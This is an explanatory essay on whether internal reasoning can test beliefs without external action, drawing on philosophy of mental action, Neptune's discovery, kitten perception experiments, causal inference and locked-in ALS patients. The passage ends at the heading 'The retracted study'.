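# Can purely internal reasoning be checked against reality?

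## What does it mean to check a thought against reality?

People test many of their beliefs by acting on them and seeing what happens. A cook who thinks the soup needs salt adds some and tastes it. A driver who thinks the side road is quicker takes it and checks the time. Each can compare the result with an expectation. An expectation here means whatever a person's stored knowledge implies will happen, even if they haven't spelled it out. Someone who only does a sum, imagines a conversation or plans a journey also gets a result, but it comes from the same mind that posed the question. How much such a result is worth as a test is a problem in epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge) and cognitive science.

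One strict answer is that only external action, meaning something a thinker does that changes the world outside it, lets the thinker compare the consequences it expected with those that followed. A mental action can't do this because it returns only what the mind already contains. The argument is that a test of an expectation must be able to show that the expectation is wrong. What a person calculates or imagines comes from the same knowledge that is being tested, so where that knowledge is wrong, the result will be wrong in the same way and the two will match. Beliefs can be perfectly consistent with one another, which philosophers call coherence, and still be false.

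The rest of the argument does not support the last step. Even if a test needs a result from outside the thinker's own knowledge, it does not follow that the thinker must have produced that result.

### The comparison loop

The procedure is easier to judge when written out. A thinker has an internal model M, the stored knowledge from which it generates expectations. It is in a situation x and considers an action a. Running the model gives an expected result, M(x, a). The thinker then acts and receives a result y. The difference between the two is the prediction error:

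y − M(x, a)

The thinker uses this error to correct M, so that its next expectation in the same situation is closer to what happened. A simple rule is to add a fixed share of the error, say half, to the old expectation.

In *Learning Through Simulation* (2020), the philosopher Sara Aronowitz and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo imagine a golfer whose motor model (the stored knowledge that guides movement) is off to the left, so the golfer tends to predict that balls will land farther left than they do. Some made-up numbers illustrate the loop. If we measure positions from where the ball really lands and count left as negative, a model that places the ball 30 cm to the left gives M(x, a) = −30. The golfer swings, the ball lands at y = 0, and the error is 0 − (−30) = 30 cm. Correcting half of it moves the expectation to −15. A second swing of the same kind gives an error of 15 and moves the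 expectation to −7.5. After five swings, less than a centimetre of the original error remains.

Real swings vary, so the golfer's expectation never quite settles. If the golfer corrects it by half the error each time, it hovers around the true average, with a spread a little over half that of the swings. With a smaller correction, it stays closer to the average but takes more swings to get there.

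Suppose the golfer now only imagines the swing. The model determines where the imagined ball lands, so y equals M(x, a). The expected and imagined landing points are both −30, so the error is zero, and the correction, which is half the error, is also zero. After a thousand imagined swings, the model still places the ball 30 cm too far left, and the golfer may well feel more confident for having seen it land there every time.

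Aronowitz and Lombrozo add that the output of an imagined swing is probably noisy, though this doesn't change the picture much. One imagined ball drops at −33 and the next at −26. These drops scatter around −30, where the model is, and carry no information about 0, where the grass is. If a golfer treated each deviation as a real error and corrected for it, the expectation would wander, and would be as likely to move away from the true spot as towards it.

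The paper should not be cited in support of the strict claim. In its golfer example, the real and simulated swings do different jobs, and the correction takes one of each. Two simulated swings would not be enough, and neither would two real ones, since the golfer would have two landing spots and no expectation to subtract from them. (This may be slightly too strong. Surprise at a bad shot suggests that an ordinary swing carries an unspoken expectation, but in that case the expectation is still there.) The paper also argues that simulation can itself train the model that produces it. So half of any comparison with reality has to be internal, the subtraction also happens in the head, and only y has to come from elsewhere.

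The error alone also doesn't show what caused it. A gap of 30 cm could mean that M is wrong, that the golfer misread x (the ground slopes), or that the golfer meant to perform a but did something else. In the paper's example, the golfer has to ask where the difference comes from, and concludes that the imagined swing left out some important factor. Going from an error to a correction takes reasoning, which can go wrong even when y is perfectly accurate.

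### What a mental action is

The strict claim depends on a contrast between external and mental action. Antonia Peacocke's *Mental Action* describes mental actions as things you do with your mind, just as bodily actions are things you do with your body. Adding 67 and 78 on purpose is a mental action, whereas feeling a tickle in your throat is something that merely happens to you.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has a narrower account of mental action. His examples in *The Problem of Mental Action* (2017) include mental calculation, deliberately directing attention and trying to retrieve a series of images from memory. He proposes that in such cases the thinker typically wants to know something. The goal of adding 2 and 3, for example, is the state of "knowing the sum of 2 + 3". These actions involve no muscles to control and no flow of sensation that a bodily movement could alter,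 and when they succeed, they usually change what the thinker knows rather than the outside world. He contrasts them with mind wandering, in which thoughts may serve some purpose but the person has no conscious goal and cannot stop the episode while it lasts. Metzinger considers the ability to stop central to mental autonomy. By that standard most thinking is not action, and Peacocke reports that Metzinger has put the inactive share of conscious mental life at two-thirds.

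Mental actions can fail, and a thinker can sometimes catch the failure from the inside. In one of Peacocke's examples, a person silently recites the American pledge of allegiance, guided by the intention to recite it, and corrects any departure from the real text. The intention sets a standard of success, and the person checks the recitation by comparing each word with the word remembered. But if the person learned the pledge wrongly at school, the recitation will match the memory and both will be wrong. An internal check like this one tests a thought only against the same thinker's other thoughts, so it can't detect an error in the memory itself.

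Some mental actions, such as paying attention, can bring in new information from outside the mind. Metzinger counts focusing on a perceptual object as a mental action, and one of the goals he mentions is seeing such an object "more clearly and in greater detail". Someone who stares at a distant road sign and, by concentrating, makes out the last word has learned something about the sign without touching it or moving. Calculation, by contrast, returns only what the mind already contains, as does memory when it works properly. Whether an action is mental depends on what the thinker does, regardless of where the information comes from.

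Galen Strawson, a British philosopher, doubts that much of thinking is action. In *Mental ballistics* (2003), he allows that a person can set the mind at a problem, but "the rest is waiting, seeing if anything happens" (quoted in George Seli's *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, 2017). Seli gives the example of dividing 1216 by 8. The thinker makes an effort, and "divide 12 by 8" comes to mind. With a little more effort, the thinker gets 1 with a remainder of 4, and eventually 152. On Strawson's view, the efforts are actions but the thoughts that follow are not, because nobody directly controls which thought comes to mind. Seli replies that direct control is unreasonable to demand. A person who switches on a washing machine acts without controlling how each shirt tumbles, and a thinker who could specify the quotient in advance would not need to divide. He adds that even the efforts Strawson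 accepts as actions would fail the demand. The reply seems sound, and Peacocke reads Strawson as limiting the scope of mental action, not denying that it exists. The strict claim depends little on who is right, because even if 152 comes to mind unbidden and surprises the thinker as an outside event would, it still comes from what the thinker knows about division.

### Three conditions in one claim

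The strict claim treats three different conditions as one. The first is external input, which is information that reaches the thinker from outside, whether or not the thinker did anything to get it. The second is the thinker's own action on the world. The third is returning effects, where what reaches the thinker is a consequence of what it did. On the golf course, some of these conditions can easily be met without the others.

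| Case | External input about a landing | Own external action | Effect returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The golfer swings and watches the ball land | yes | yes | yes |
| The golfer watches another player's ball land | yes | no | no |
| The golfer swings into fog and never finds the ball | no | yes | no |
| The golfer swings into fog, then watches another player's ball | yes | yes | no |
| The golfer imagines a swing | no | no | no |

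The last condition includes the other two, because an effect can return only if an action caused it and an input brought it back. The other two can be met without the last, as the fourth row shows. Anyone who makes the strict claim is therefore asserting the most demanding of the three conditions, which an argument for external input alone does not establish.

The arithmetic of the loop supports only one of the conditions, that the input be external. The subtraction works whenever y comes from outside M. It uses a only as a description of the action, so it doesn't matter who acted. If a golfer expects −30 cm and watches another player make the same swing from the same spot, the error is still 30 cm. The other conditions need a different argument, perhaps that a bystander has difficulty knowing which a went with which y.

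### Dewey and Lewis

Among earlier philosophers, John Dewey came close to stating the claim outright. In the chapter "Intellectual and Practical Studies" of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he writes that the analysis and rearrangement of facts on which knowledge depends cannot be had "purely mentally". People who want to find something out must do something to the things they are studying; "they have to alter conditions". His model is the laboratory. A tradesman pours acid on metal to make a product, but doing the same thing to learn what happens contains the principle of experimental science. Infants also learn what behaviour to expect from things by handling, throwing and pounding them.

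Dewey was arguing against two groups, which belong at different points in the table. By his account, the Greek philosophers ranked reason above practice and thought true knowledge didn't require doing anything. The empiricists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries wanted input from objects, but thought the mind would receive it more faithfully the more passive it was. To answer the Greeks, Dewey only has to show that knowledge needs external input, but to answer the empiricists he has to show that it needs action as well. His main evidence is that science took off when people began to experiment. This is good evidence that experiment is productive, but weaker support for his conclusion that there is no genuine knowledge "except as the offspring of doing". He also uses "doing" loosely. He counts using a telescope as acting on the objects of sense, although pointing one at Jupiter doesn't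 change Jupiter. If that is enough, his requirement is much milder than the phrase "alter conditions" suggests.

C. I. Lewis, a Harvard philosopher of the next generation, made this comparison part of what a belief means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, he held that a belief about an object amounts to an indefinitely large set of predictions, each of the form: given sensory cue S, if I do A, then in all probability E will follow. Believing that there is a doorknob in front of you means expecting, among other things, that if you seem to see one and reach out to grasp it, you will feel something hard and round. Lewis thought this emphasis on agency separated him from the logical positivists, who also tied meaning to verification.

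In his view, no number of such tests makes the belief certain, but a few can make it practically certain, provided that E would have been unlikely had the belief been false. Suppose the knob is equally likely to be real or painted on, and a grasp gives the hard, round feeling with a probability of 0.95 if the knob is real and 0.01 if it is painted. After one successful grasp, the probability that the knob is real is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01), or about 0.99. An imagined grasp gives the feeling too, but it leaves the odds even because it depends on the thinker and not on the door, so it gives the feeling equally often whether the knob is real or painted. This is the golfer's zero error expressed in terms of probability, and it is probably the best argument for the strict claim.

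Lewis, however, requires less of the action than the claim does. One of his tests of the sheet of paper is to move your eyes, which does nothing to the paper, and notice that it shifts in your view. In his later work, confirmation depends on the felt experience of acting and the experience that follows. He also insisted that a belief must be credible before anyone tests it, based on past experience and memory, or it could not guide action. So what a mind "already contains" includes the record of earlier tests.

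### Facts about the world and facts about what follows

Lewis also made an exception that the strict claim leaves out. He wrote in 1946 that people's mistakes about what their own concepts imply are "intrinsically possible of correction merely by taking thought of the matter", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who measures a triangle and gets angles that do not add up to 180 degrees keeps the theorem and concludes that the measurement was bad or that the figure was not a Euclidean triangle. The theorem is a fact about what follows from what, as is 1216 / 8 = 152, and a thinker who gets such a fact wrong can often correct the mistake without observing anything. Where a ball will land, by contrast, is a fact about the world.

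W. V. Quine, Lewis's most influential critic, argued that the difference is only one of degree. In his view, experience tests a person's beliefs together, and an observation that persisted could in principle lead people to revise a law of logic instead of some belief about the apparatus. He may be right about logic, but someone who has made a multiplication error can find it without making another observation.

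The two kinds of fact are hard to separate in practice, because the thinker has to work out what to expect. Suppose a golfer believes, correctly, that on a six-metre putt each degree the clubface turns left sends the ball 10 cm to the left. The face is 3 degrees off, but the golfer multiplies wrongly and expects a miss of 20 cm. The ball misses by 30 cm. The 10 cm error is real, but the golfer trusts the arithmetic, blames the belief, and raises the figure from 10 to about 13 cm per degree. On the next such putt, the golfer multiplies correctly, expects a miss of 40 cm, and is wrong again.

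## Must a thinker act, or is it enough to watch?

A golfer who watches another player's ball land can find the same 30 cm error as one who swings. If that holds generally, a thinker could correct its internal model without acting, as long as it kept receiving information from outside. Galen Strawson, the philosopher who doubts that much of thinking is action, imagined creatures that receive such information but don't act.

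### The Weather Watchers

Strawson's book *Mental Reality* (1994) describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent beings rooted to the ground who take a great interest in the weather. They have sensations, beliefs and desires, but cannot move, speak or behave in any way.

Strawson was arguing against the theory that wanting something is a disposition to act so as to get it. If the Weather Watchers can want sunshine, the theory is false. The case fits his general approach in *Mental Reality*, where he takes the main candidates for mental phenomena to be "in the head" and sets aside the suggestion that behaviour might itself count as mental. The philosopher Neil Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds against the theory and adds more ordinary examples, such as a mother who wants her child to apologise without being prompted by her. Her not acting is part of what she wants.

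Expectations matter more than wants when checking thoughts against reality. Suppose a Weather Watcher expects rain on nine days out of ten when the wind is in the west. Over the next ten days of west wind, it rains on five. A rival view is that the west wind makes no difference and half of all days are wet. Any given sequence of five wet and five dry days has a probability of 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ under the original expectation and 0.5¹⁰ under the rival view. The second probability is about 165 times the first. The Weather Watcher now has good reason to think its expectation was wrong, and some idea by how much, without having moved.

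A creature that expects sun and gets rain can learn that it was mistaken. It can't learn this from wanting sun and getting rain, because there was nothing wrong with the want. Roughley describes wanting as setting a standard, of the form "Let it be the case that p". Strawson imagines creatures that want without acting, but he ties wanting to pleasure and displeasure. Roughley asks why, if we can imagine such creatures, we can't also imagine ones that want without feeling. His "Disaffected Weather Watchers" have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure but still note whether the weather meets their standards. The one capacity he thinks they must keep is belief, because a creature can't want something to be the case unless it grasps what it is for its attitudes to conform to the way things are. A creature that grasps this already has the idea of comparing a thought with reality, even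 if it can neither act nor feel.

Michael Smith (1998) criticised the story in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, and Strawson answered him in *Replies to Noam Chomsky, Pierre Jacob, Michael Smith, and Paul Snowdon*. A defender of the dispositional theory could say that the Weather Watchers do have dispositions to act but lack the bodies to show them, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. Strawson can reply that he has described creatures who are not built to behave in any way. Whoever is right about wanting, the defence does little to support the strict claim, because that claim requires the thinker to act and receive the consequences, and a disposition that never leads to action has no such consequences.

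The Weather Watchers can't act, but their beliefs would still be open to refutation. On C. I. Lewis's account, believing in a doorknob means expecting certain feelings on reaching for it, so a creature that can't reach for anything seems unable to believe in doorknobs. A Weather Watcher can, however, replace "if I do A" with "if A happens". For example, it can expect a hill to disappear if a cloud drifts in front of it. Its beliefs would probably involve fewer expectations than ours, with none about the weight of a hailstone in the hand.

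### A planet found by looking

Astronomers are in much the same position as the Weather Watchers, because they can't experiment on planets. By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists several explanations that were proposed. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of its motion, blamed inaccurate old observations. Others suggested a collision with a comet, a medium that slowed the planet, a massive moon, a law of gravity that changed at great distances, or another planet nobody had seen. Further observation ruled out several of these. New sightings soon departed from Bouvard's tables too, so errors in the old observations could not be the whole problem, and a single collision could not explain an orbit that kept changing.

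In Paris, Urbain Le Verrier worked backwards from the deviations to the planet that would produce them. On 18 September 1846 he wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory. In the letter, printed in translation in *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021), he gave 326°32' as the planet's heliocentric longitude (its direction as seen from the Sun) on 1 January 1847. He also predicted that the planet would show a disc more than 3 seconds of arc across.

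The letter arrived on 23 September, and that night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, searched for a disc for about an hour without finding one. Then d'Arrest remembered a new star chart that the observatory had not yet sent out. Galle called out the stars he saw and d'Arrest looked for each on the chart, until Galle called out one that wasn't on it. By the next evening it had moved about a minute of arc against the stars.

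| Quantity | Le Verrier's expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heliocentric longitude on 23 September 1846 | 325°58' | 326°57' |
| Apparent diameter | just over 3" | 2.7" to 2.9" |
| Distance from the Sun, in Earth–Sun distances | 33 | about 30 |
| Time to complete an orbit | 217 years | about 165 years |

Krajnović's longitudes differ by 59 minutes of arc, about twice the width of the Moon. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) gives the error as 52 minutes, and *That Star Is Not on the Map* gives it as just over a degree. The prediction did well by any of these figures, since Le Verrier had put an uncertainty of about 10 degrees on his first estimate in June. It could also have failed. The English mathematician John Couch Adams was working on the same problem, but he published nothing before the discovery and his estimates ranged over more than 20 degrees,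 so a planet almost anywhere in that stretch of sky would have been close to one of them.

The rest of Le Verrier's model was less accurate. According to the European Space Agency's note *23 September* (2004), a search a few years earlier or later would not have found Neptune anywhere near the predicted location. This seems too strong in Le Verrier's case. His figures imply that the planet was moving at just under 2 degrees a year, while Neptune moves at about 2.2, so after 1846 the error would have grown by about a degree every five years. But errors of that size are enormous by the standards of astronomy. Astronomers discovered both the planet and the error in its predicted orbit by observation.

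Galle and d'Arrest also needed a star chart to compare the sky with. It was, in effect, a written expectation about which stars that part of the sky contained, and Galle told Le Verrier that "it is mainly the chart that facilitated the search". Other astronomers had seen Neptune without recognising it. Galileo saw it in 1613, and John Lamont saw it in Munich on 11 September 1846, twelve days before Galle. James Challis, who was searching for the planet from Cambridge that summer, observed it three times and missed it each time.

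### Is pointing a telescope an action?

A defender of the strict claim could reply that Galle did act. He turned a large telescope towards a particular part of the sky. That changed the world outside him, if only by moving the telescope, and it partly determined what he saw.

Roughley's paper distinguishes two effects of wanting something: action to bring it about, and "epistemic action" to find out whether it is so. Galle took epistemic action when he turned the telescope. This determined whether he would get an answer, but did not affect what the answer was. If he had gone to the director's birthday party that evening instead, Neptune would still have been at 326°57'. A golf ball, by contrast, lands where it does because of the swing. If using a telescope counts as acting, as Dewey held, then opening one's eyes would also satisfy the strict claim.

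The thinker who makes a prediction doesn't have to make the observation that tests it. Le Verrier learned from a letter that Neptune had been found, although he had asked for the search. He can't have caused Michel Lalande's sightings of the planet in 1795, because they came sixteen years before he was born. They are still a good test of the orbit he calculated, which implies a position for Neptune in 1795 as well as in 1846.

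### The kitten that walked and the kitten that was carried

Galle could already see, judge positions and compare what he saw with a chart, abilities he had acquired over a lifetime of moving about. Perhaps a thinker must learn how to watch by acting before it can check its expectations by watching. The Weather Watchers don't show whether this is true, because Strawson supposes that they have beliefs and doesn't have to explain how they got them.

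Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the best-known experiment on the question in 1963. They reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movements pulled the other along so that both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign of being able to.

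Held's explanation was that an animal learns to see by relating its own movements to the changes in what it sees. He once suggested that the brain stores copies of its motor commands for this purpose. The walking kitten could learn how each step changed its view. The carried kitten saw the same changes but had no steps of its own to relate them to.

In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether the carried kittens could see depth but had become reluctant to move in response to what they saw. They let the same kitten walk with one eye uncovered and carried it with the other uncovered. It later passed the visual cliff test when using the eye it had walked with and failed when using the other. A general reluctance to move would have affected its performance with both eyes.

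Held's group found something similar in people. In 1958 Held and Hein had participants look at their own hands through a prism that shifted the view sideways. Participants who moved their hands themselves learned to compensate, but those who kept their hands still or had them moved by an experimenter did not. In a later study, participants wearing prisms adapted when they walked but not when an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair.

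Other researchers had trouble reproducing these results. Several studies with people found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and some found adaptation with no movement at all. One explanation is that someone looking through a prism sees their hand in one place and feels it in another, which gives them the same error to correct whoever moves the hand. Irving Rock concluded in 1966 that self-generated movement matters "only because it allows for certain kinds of information to be registered". By the late 1970s, most researchers thought such movement could help adaptation but was not essential to it.

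The kitten experiment was particularly difficult to replicate. Richard Walk and colleagues suspected in 1988 that the carried kittens had stopped paying attention. They let some kittens watch toy cars race round a track and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups later discriminated depth on the visual cliff, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. The kittens that watched the cars are stronger evidence for the attention account, because the drivers controlled their own motion. Attention may also explain the two-eye result, since a kitten might look around when it walks and lose interest when it is carried.

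This criticism still leaves a role for activity. Metzinger counts directing one's attention as a mental action, so the kittens may still have had to act, though not in a way that changed the room. Later evidence also indicates that a person's own movement affects what they see. Mark Wexler found in 2003 that people perceive the same ambiguous visual motion differently depending on whether they move their own heads or someone else moves them.

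Even if Held and Hein were entirely right about kittens, the strict claim would not follow. Their experiment concerns how an animal acquires an ability, and an animal that needed to walk in order to learn to see could still use its sight afterwards to test expectations about things it never touches. (Whether a mind keeps such abilities when it can no longer act, as in some paralysed patients, is a separate question.)

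### Seeing and setting

There is one kind of expectation that watching can fail to test however long it continues. Suppose a Weather Watcher can see a windmill and has never come across one before. Let X = 1 when the mill is turning and Y = 1 when there is a strong wind. After many days it has these figures:

P(X=1, Y=1) = P(X=0, Y=0) = 0.4

P(X=1, Y=0) = P(X=0, Y=1) = 0.1

When the mill is turning, the probability of a strong wind is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. The Weather Watcher knows nothing about mills, so it could equally suppose that the wind turns the mill or that the mill makes the wind, like a fan.

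Both hypotheses fit the figures perfectly. If X causes Y, the mill turns on half of all days and produces a wind with probability 0.8 when it does, so the two occur together on 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of days. If Y causes X, the wind blows on half of all days and turns the mill with probability 0.8, which also gives 0.4. The other three combinations agree too. Another ten thousand days of records would be equally probable under either hypothesis, so they would not change the odds between them, just as Lewis's imagined grasp of the doorknob did not change the odds there. The records do show that the mill and the wind are related, because they match on four-fifths of days and would match on only half if they were unrelated.

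An intervention distinguishes between the hypotheses. Intervening on X means setting its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. For example, someone could turn the mill by machine on days picked by coin toss.

| | X causes Y (the mill makes the wind) | Y causes X (the wind turns the mill) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of wind when the mill is seen turning | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of wind when someone sets the mill turning | 0.8 | 0.5 |

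If the mill makes the wind, it does so regardless of what turns the mill, so the probability of wind stays at 0.8. If the wind turns the mill, turning it by machine does not affect the wind, which blows on half of these days, as on any others. After 20 such days, 10 of them windy, the odds favour the second hypothesis by about 87 to 1.

The test does not rule out the possibility that the time of day accounts for both the wind and the mill's turning. The wind may rise in the afternoon, when the miller happens to work. Setting the mill turning would give 0.5 on this hypothesis as well. To rule it out, one could set the wind, or compare windy and calm days at the same hour.

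This is the first good argument for the strict claim, but it supports only the need for intervention, which someone other than the thinker can carry out. A Weather Watcher that sees somebody else turn the mill, and knows that a coin toss determined the days, gets the same 0.5. AI systems trained on recorded data are in a similar position when the records include other people's experiments.

Not every action is an intervention. Suppose a miller releases the brake only when it feels breezy, and finds that a strong wind accompanies four out of five releases. This could be because the breeze prompted the release, but a miller who forgot about the breeze might conclude that releasing the brake brings the wind. Acting still has an advantage over watching, because people often know why they acted and can choose to let a coin toss decide when to act.

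### How many experiments does it take?

*Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments* (2017) defines two causal structures as Markov equivalent when every probability distribution compatible with one is also compatible with the other. The simplest example is "X causes Y" and "Y causes X". A thinker who only watches, and knows only which variables depend on which, can identify the group of equivalent structures but not which one is correct.

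Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to identify the causal structure completely. For N variables, where N is greater than 2, N − 1 experiments are enough if each can randomise only one variable, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, the figure is log₂ N + 1, with the logarithm rounded down. For 8 variables this is 4 experiments instead of 7, and for 1,000 variables, 10 instead of 999.

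The proof depends on what an experiment shows about a pair of variables. An experiment that randomises only one of them shows whether that variable affects the other. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether they are linked, and one that randomises both shows nothing about the pair. With four variables A, B, C and D, an experimenter can randomise A and B together, and then A and C. Every pair has then had one variable randomised and the other left alone at least once. But both experiments cut A off from its causes, so they can't distinguish whether D causes A or the two are unconnected. A third experiment, in which the experimenter randomises nothing and only watches, settles this.

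So passive observation counts as one of the experiments, and the minimum for two variables is one passive observation and one intervention. If someone sets the windmill turning, the chance of wind is 0.5 whether the wind normally turns the mill or the two are unrelated. Earlier records, from days when nobody interfered, show that they are connected. Setting the wind as well would also show this, but that takes a second intervention. Eberhardt and colleagues note more generally that intervening on a variable hides information about what influences it.

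These results rest on the strong assumptions that there are no unmeasured common causes, no bias in which cases get into the sample, and no feedback loops. They also assume that each experiment reveals exactly which variables depend on which, whereas 20 days of turning a mill give only an estimate. With real data and hidden causes, the number of experiments needed could be much larger.

But they describe the worst case, in which every variable is connected to every other. Watching alone can do better when some of the links are missing. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler each occur on half of all days, independently, and that either one wets the lawn. Across all days, knowing whether the sprinkler was on doesn't help predict rain. But among days when the lawn is wet, rain is certain if the sprinkler was off and has a probability of 0.5 if it was on. Under the assumptions above, this pattern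 arises only if both arrows point at the lawn. Someone could therefore work out that rain and the sprinkler wet the lawn, and not the other way round, without ever touching the sprinkler.

Assumptions about the form of a relationship can also replace an experiment. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (2012) cites a model in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise that does not follow the bell curve. If Y is twice X plus noise, subtracting twice X from Y leaves a remainder that is independent of X. Subtracting any multiple of Y from X leaves a remainder that still depends on Y, so the direction of cause can be found from the records alone. The thinker must know or assume that the relationship has this form, and if the assumption is wrong, the method can strongly favor the wrong direction.

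In a natural experiment, something other than an experimenter sets the variable. The usual example is the cholera epidemic of 1854 in London. Two companies supplied water to neighbouring houses, often in the same street, and one of them had moved its intake up the Thames, away from the city's sewage. John Snow compared the households and found that the other company's customers died of cholera far more often. Because he had not assigned households to companies himself, he needed a reason to think that the choice of company was unrelated to anything else that might cause cholera. That judgement can be mistaken, whereas assigning households by coin toss provides the independence by design.

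Someone who relies on natural experiments also has to wait for them. If a mill turns about once a year for reasons unconnected with the wind, a Weather Watcher needs 20 years to observe 20 such days. Somebody with a machine and a coin could collect that many in a couple of months. Some conditions may never arise unless somebody produces them. Le Verrier was lucky that Uranus had already passed close enough to Neptune for the effects to be visible, because he couldn't have arranged it.

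Watching is therefore enough to refute an expectation, contrary to the strict claim, and is sometimes the only option. Acting lets a thinker choose which of its expectations to test, and tell causes from correlations without having to trust an assumption or wait for someone else to intervene.

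## Does thinking survive when it can no longer have effects?

Strawson supposes that his Weather Watchers go on thinking without ever acting. Some real people lose every means of acting, and it is hard to find out whether they go on thinking. The usual cause is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Patients who accept artificial ventilation can live for years after losing speech and the use of their limbs. While their eyes still move, they are "locked in" and can spell out words by looking at letters. When they lose eye movement too, they enter the completely locked-in state, in which they may still be aware, hear and feel touch.

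Complete paralysis is the nearest human test of the strict claim, but it takes away only two of the claim's three conditions. The patient can't act on the world and gets back no effects of acting, but still receives external input. A patient who expects the nurse at eight and hears her arrive at nine has learned that the expectation was wrong. Paralysis can still test whether thinking depends on effects to keep going.

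Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, point out that the completely locked-in state has no universally accepted clinical definition and that the usual criterion is whether the patient has any means of communicating. So a patient counts as completely locked in partly because nobody has managed to get an answer from them. Doctors can't easily tell whether such a patient is even conscious. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, attribute this difficulty to the paralysis of the eyes.

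### Why thinking might stop

In operant learning, a behaviour continues because of its results. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever keeps pressing it. If the food stops coming, the rat presses less and less and eventually stops, which psychologists call extinction. The neuroscientist Niels Birbaumer and his colleagues proposed that intentions can die out in the same way. A completely paralysed man wants to turn over, or wants someone to switch off the television, and nothing happens. Their hypothesis is that after this happens enough times, he stops forming goals.

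The hypothesis also draws on the ideomotor theory of thought, which *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues, 2024) traces back to Aristotle and William James. The theory holds that thoughts come from perceiving movements, not the other way round. In the modern version, a stimulus prompts a response, which has an effect, and any difference between the anticipated and the actual effect changes how the person plans the next response. This is close to the comparison loop, except that the person corrects the plan instead of the model. A golfer whose ball lands to the left could correct the model by expecting the next one to land there too, or correct the plan by aiming further right. Someone whose responses never have effects has nothing to correct a plan with, and the theory implies that they will eventually stop planning.

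This argument has at least two problems. First, thoughts have results inside the mind as well as outside it. On Metzinger's account, a mental action such as a calculation aims at knowing something, so a paralysed woman who tries to remember a song and succeeds has got what she wanted. If successes like this can act as rewards, much of her thinking is still rewarded. Second, extinction does not erase what an animal has learned. A rat that has stopped pressing a lever usually starts again soon after the food returns, so a patient whose intentions had died out might recover them once they began to have effects.

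Birbaumer's group also appealed to experiments on rats. In the 1960s the psychologist Neal Miller and his colleagues paralysed rats with curare, a drug that stops the muscles from working but leaves the brain active. They kept the rats alive on a ventilator and rewarded them whenever their heart rate moved in a chosen direction. The paralysis was meant to stop the rats from changing their heart rate by tensing their muscles. The rats seemed to learn the task, but later experiments produced much weaker effects, and in 1986 Barry Dworkin and Miller himself reported that they could not replicate the result.

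*Ideomotor silence* (Birbaumer, Piccione and colleagues, 2012) treats the rats and the ALS patients as two examples of the same loss of operant learning. But the rats were paralysed for hours, not months, which leaves little time for extinction. Their failure to learn could have other explanations. Perhaps paralysis blocks this kind of learning from the start, or perhaps no rat, paralysed or not, can learn to control its heart for a reward. The drug and the ventilator may also have disturbed the circulation too much.

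The 2012 paper calls its contents "some speculations", yet it claims there is evidence that intentional thought dies out in long-term complete paralysis. It suggests that the only remaining way to communicate might be classical conditioning, in which the brain comes to respond to a statement because of what has repeatedly accompanied it. The patient would not have to want to answer.

### How much does silence show?

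The main evidence for extinction was that completely locked-in patients did not answer. Andrea Kübler and Birbaumer reviewed this evidence in *Brain-computer interfaces and communication in paralysis* (2008), a meta-analysis of 29 patients with ALS and six with other severe neurological diseases. All had trained with a brain–computer interface, a device that turns measured brain activity into a command such as selecting a letter. Kübler and Birbaumer compared how well each patient could use the device with how physically impaired the patient was.

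Performance was worse in patients with greater impairment. But seven of the patients were completely locked in, and none of them could communicate. When Kübler and Birbaumer left those seven out, the relationship disappeared. Performance failed suddenly at the completely locked-in stage instead of declining gradually, and patients who could move little besides their eyes did about as well as patients with much milder paralysis.

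We would expect a sudden failure if thinking stopped when its last effect disappeared, but also if the method stopped working at that point. A patient who still blinks can tell the experimenter whether they understood the instructions, are tired or want to continue. With a completely locked-in patient, the experimenter has to guess, and may not know whether the patient is awake. The patient's eyes may also have dried out, which makes a screen useless.

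The strength of the evidence from the seven failures depends on how often an interface fails with a completely locked-in patient who is still thinking. If it fails nine times in ten, the probability of seven failures in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If all seven patients had stopped thinking, the probability would be 1, so the failures favour extinction by only about 2 to 1. If the interface fails with thinking patients half the time, the failures favour extinction by 128 to 1. In 2008 nobody knew the true failure rate, because nobody had a completely locked-in patient who was known to be thinking.

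There was already some evidence that severe paralysis alone doesn't prevent new learning. *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2008) describes a late-stage patient with no reliable movement left who learned, through an interface, which arbitrary stimuli went together. He learned the pairs slowly, but then grouped the stimuli into equivalence classes, as healthy people do. For example, someone who has learned that A goes with B and B with C treats A and C as going together without further training. The paper describes the result as preliminary because it came from one patient.

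### The retracted study

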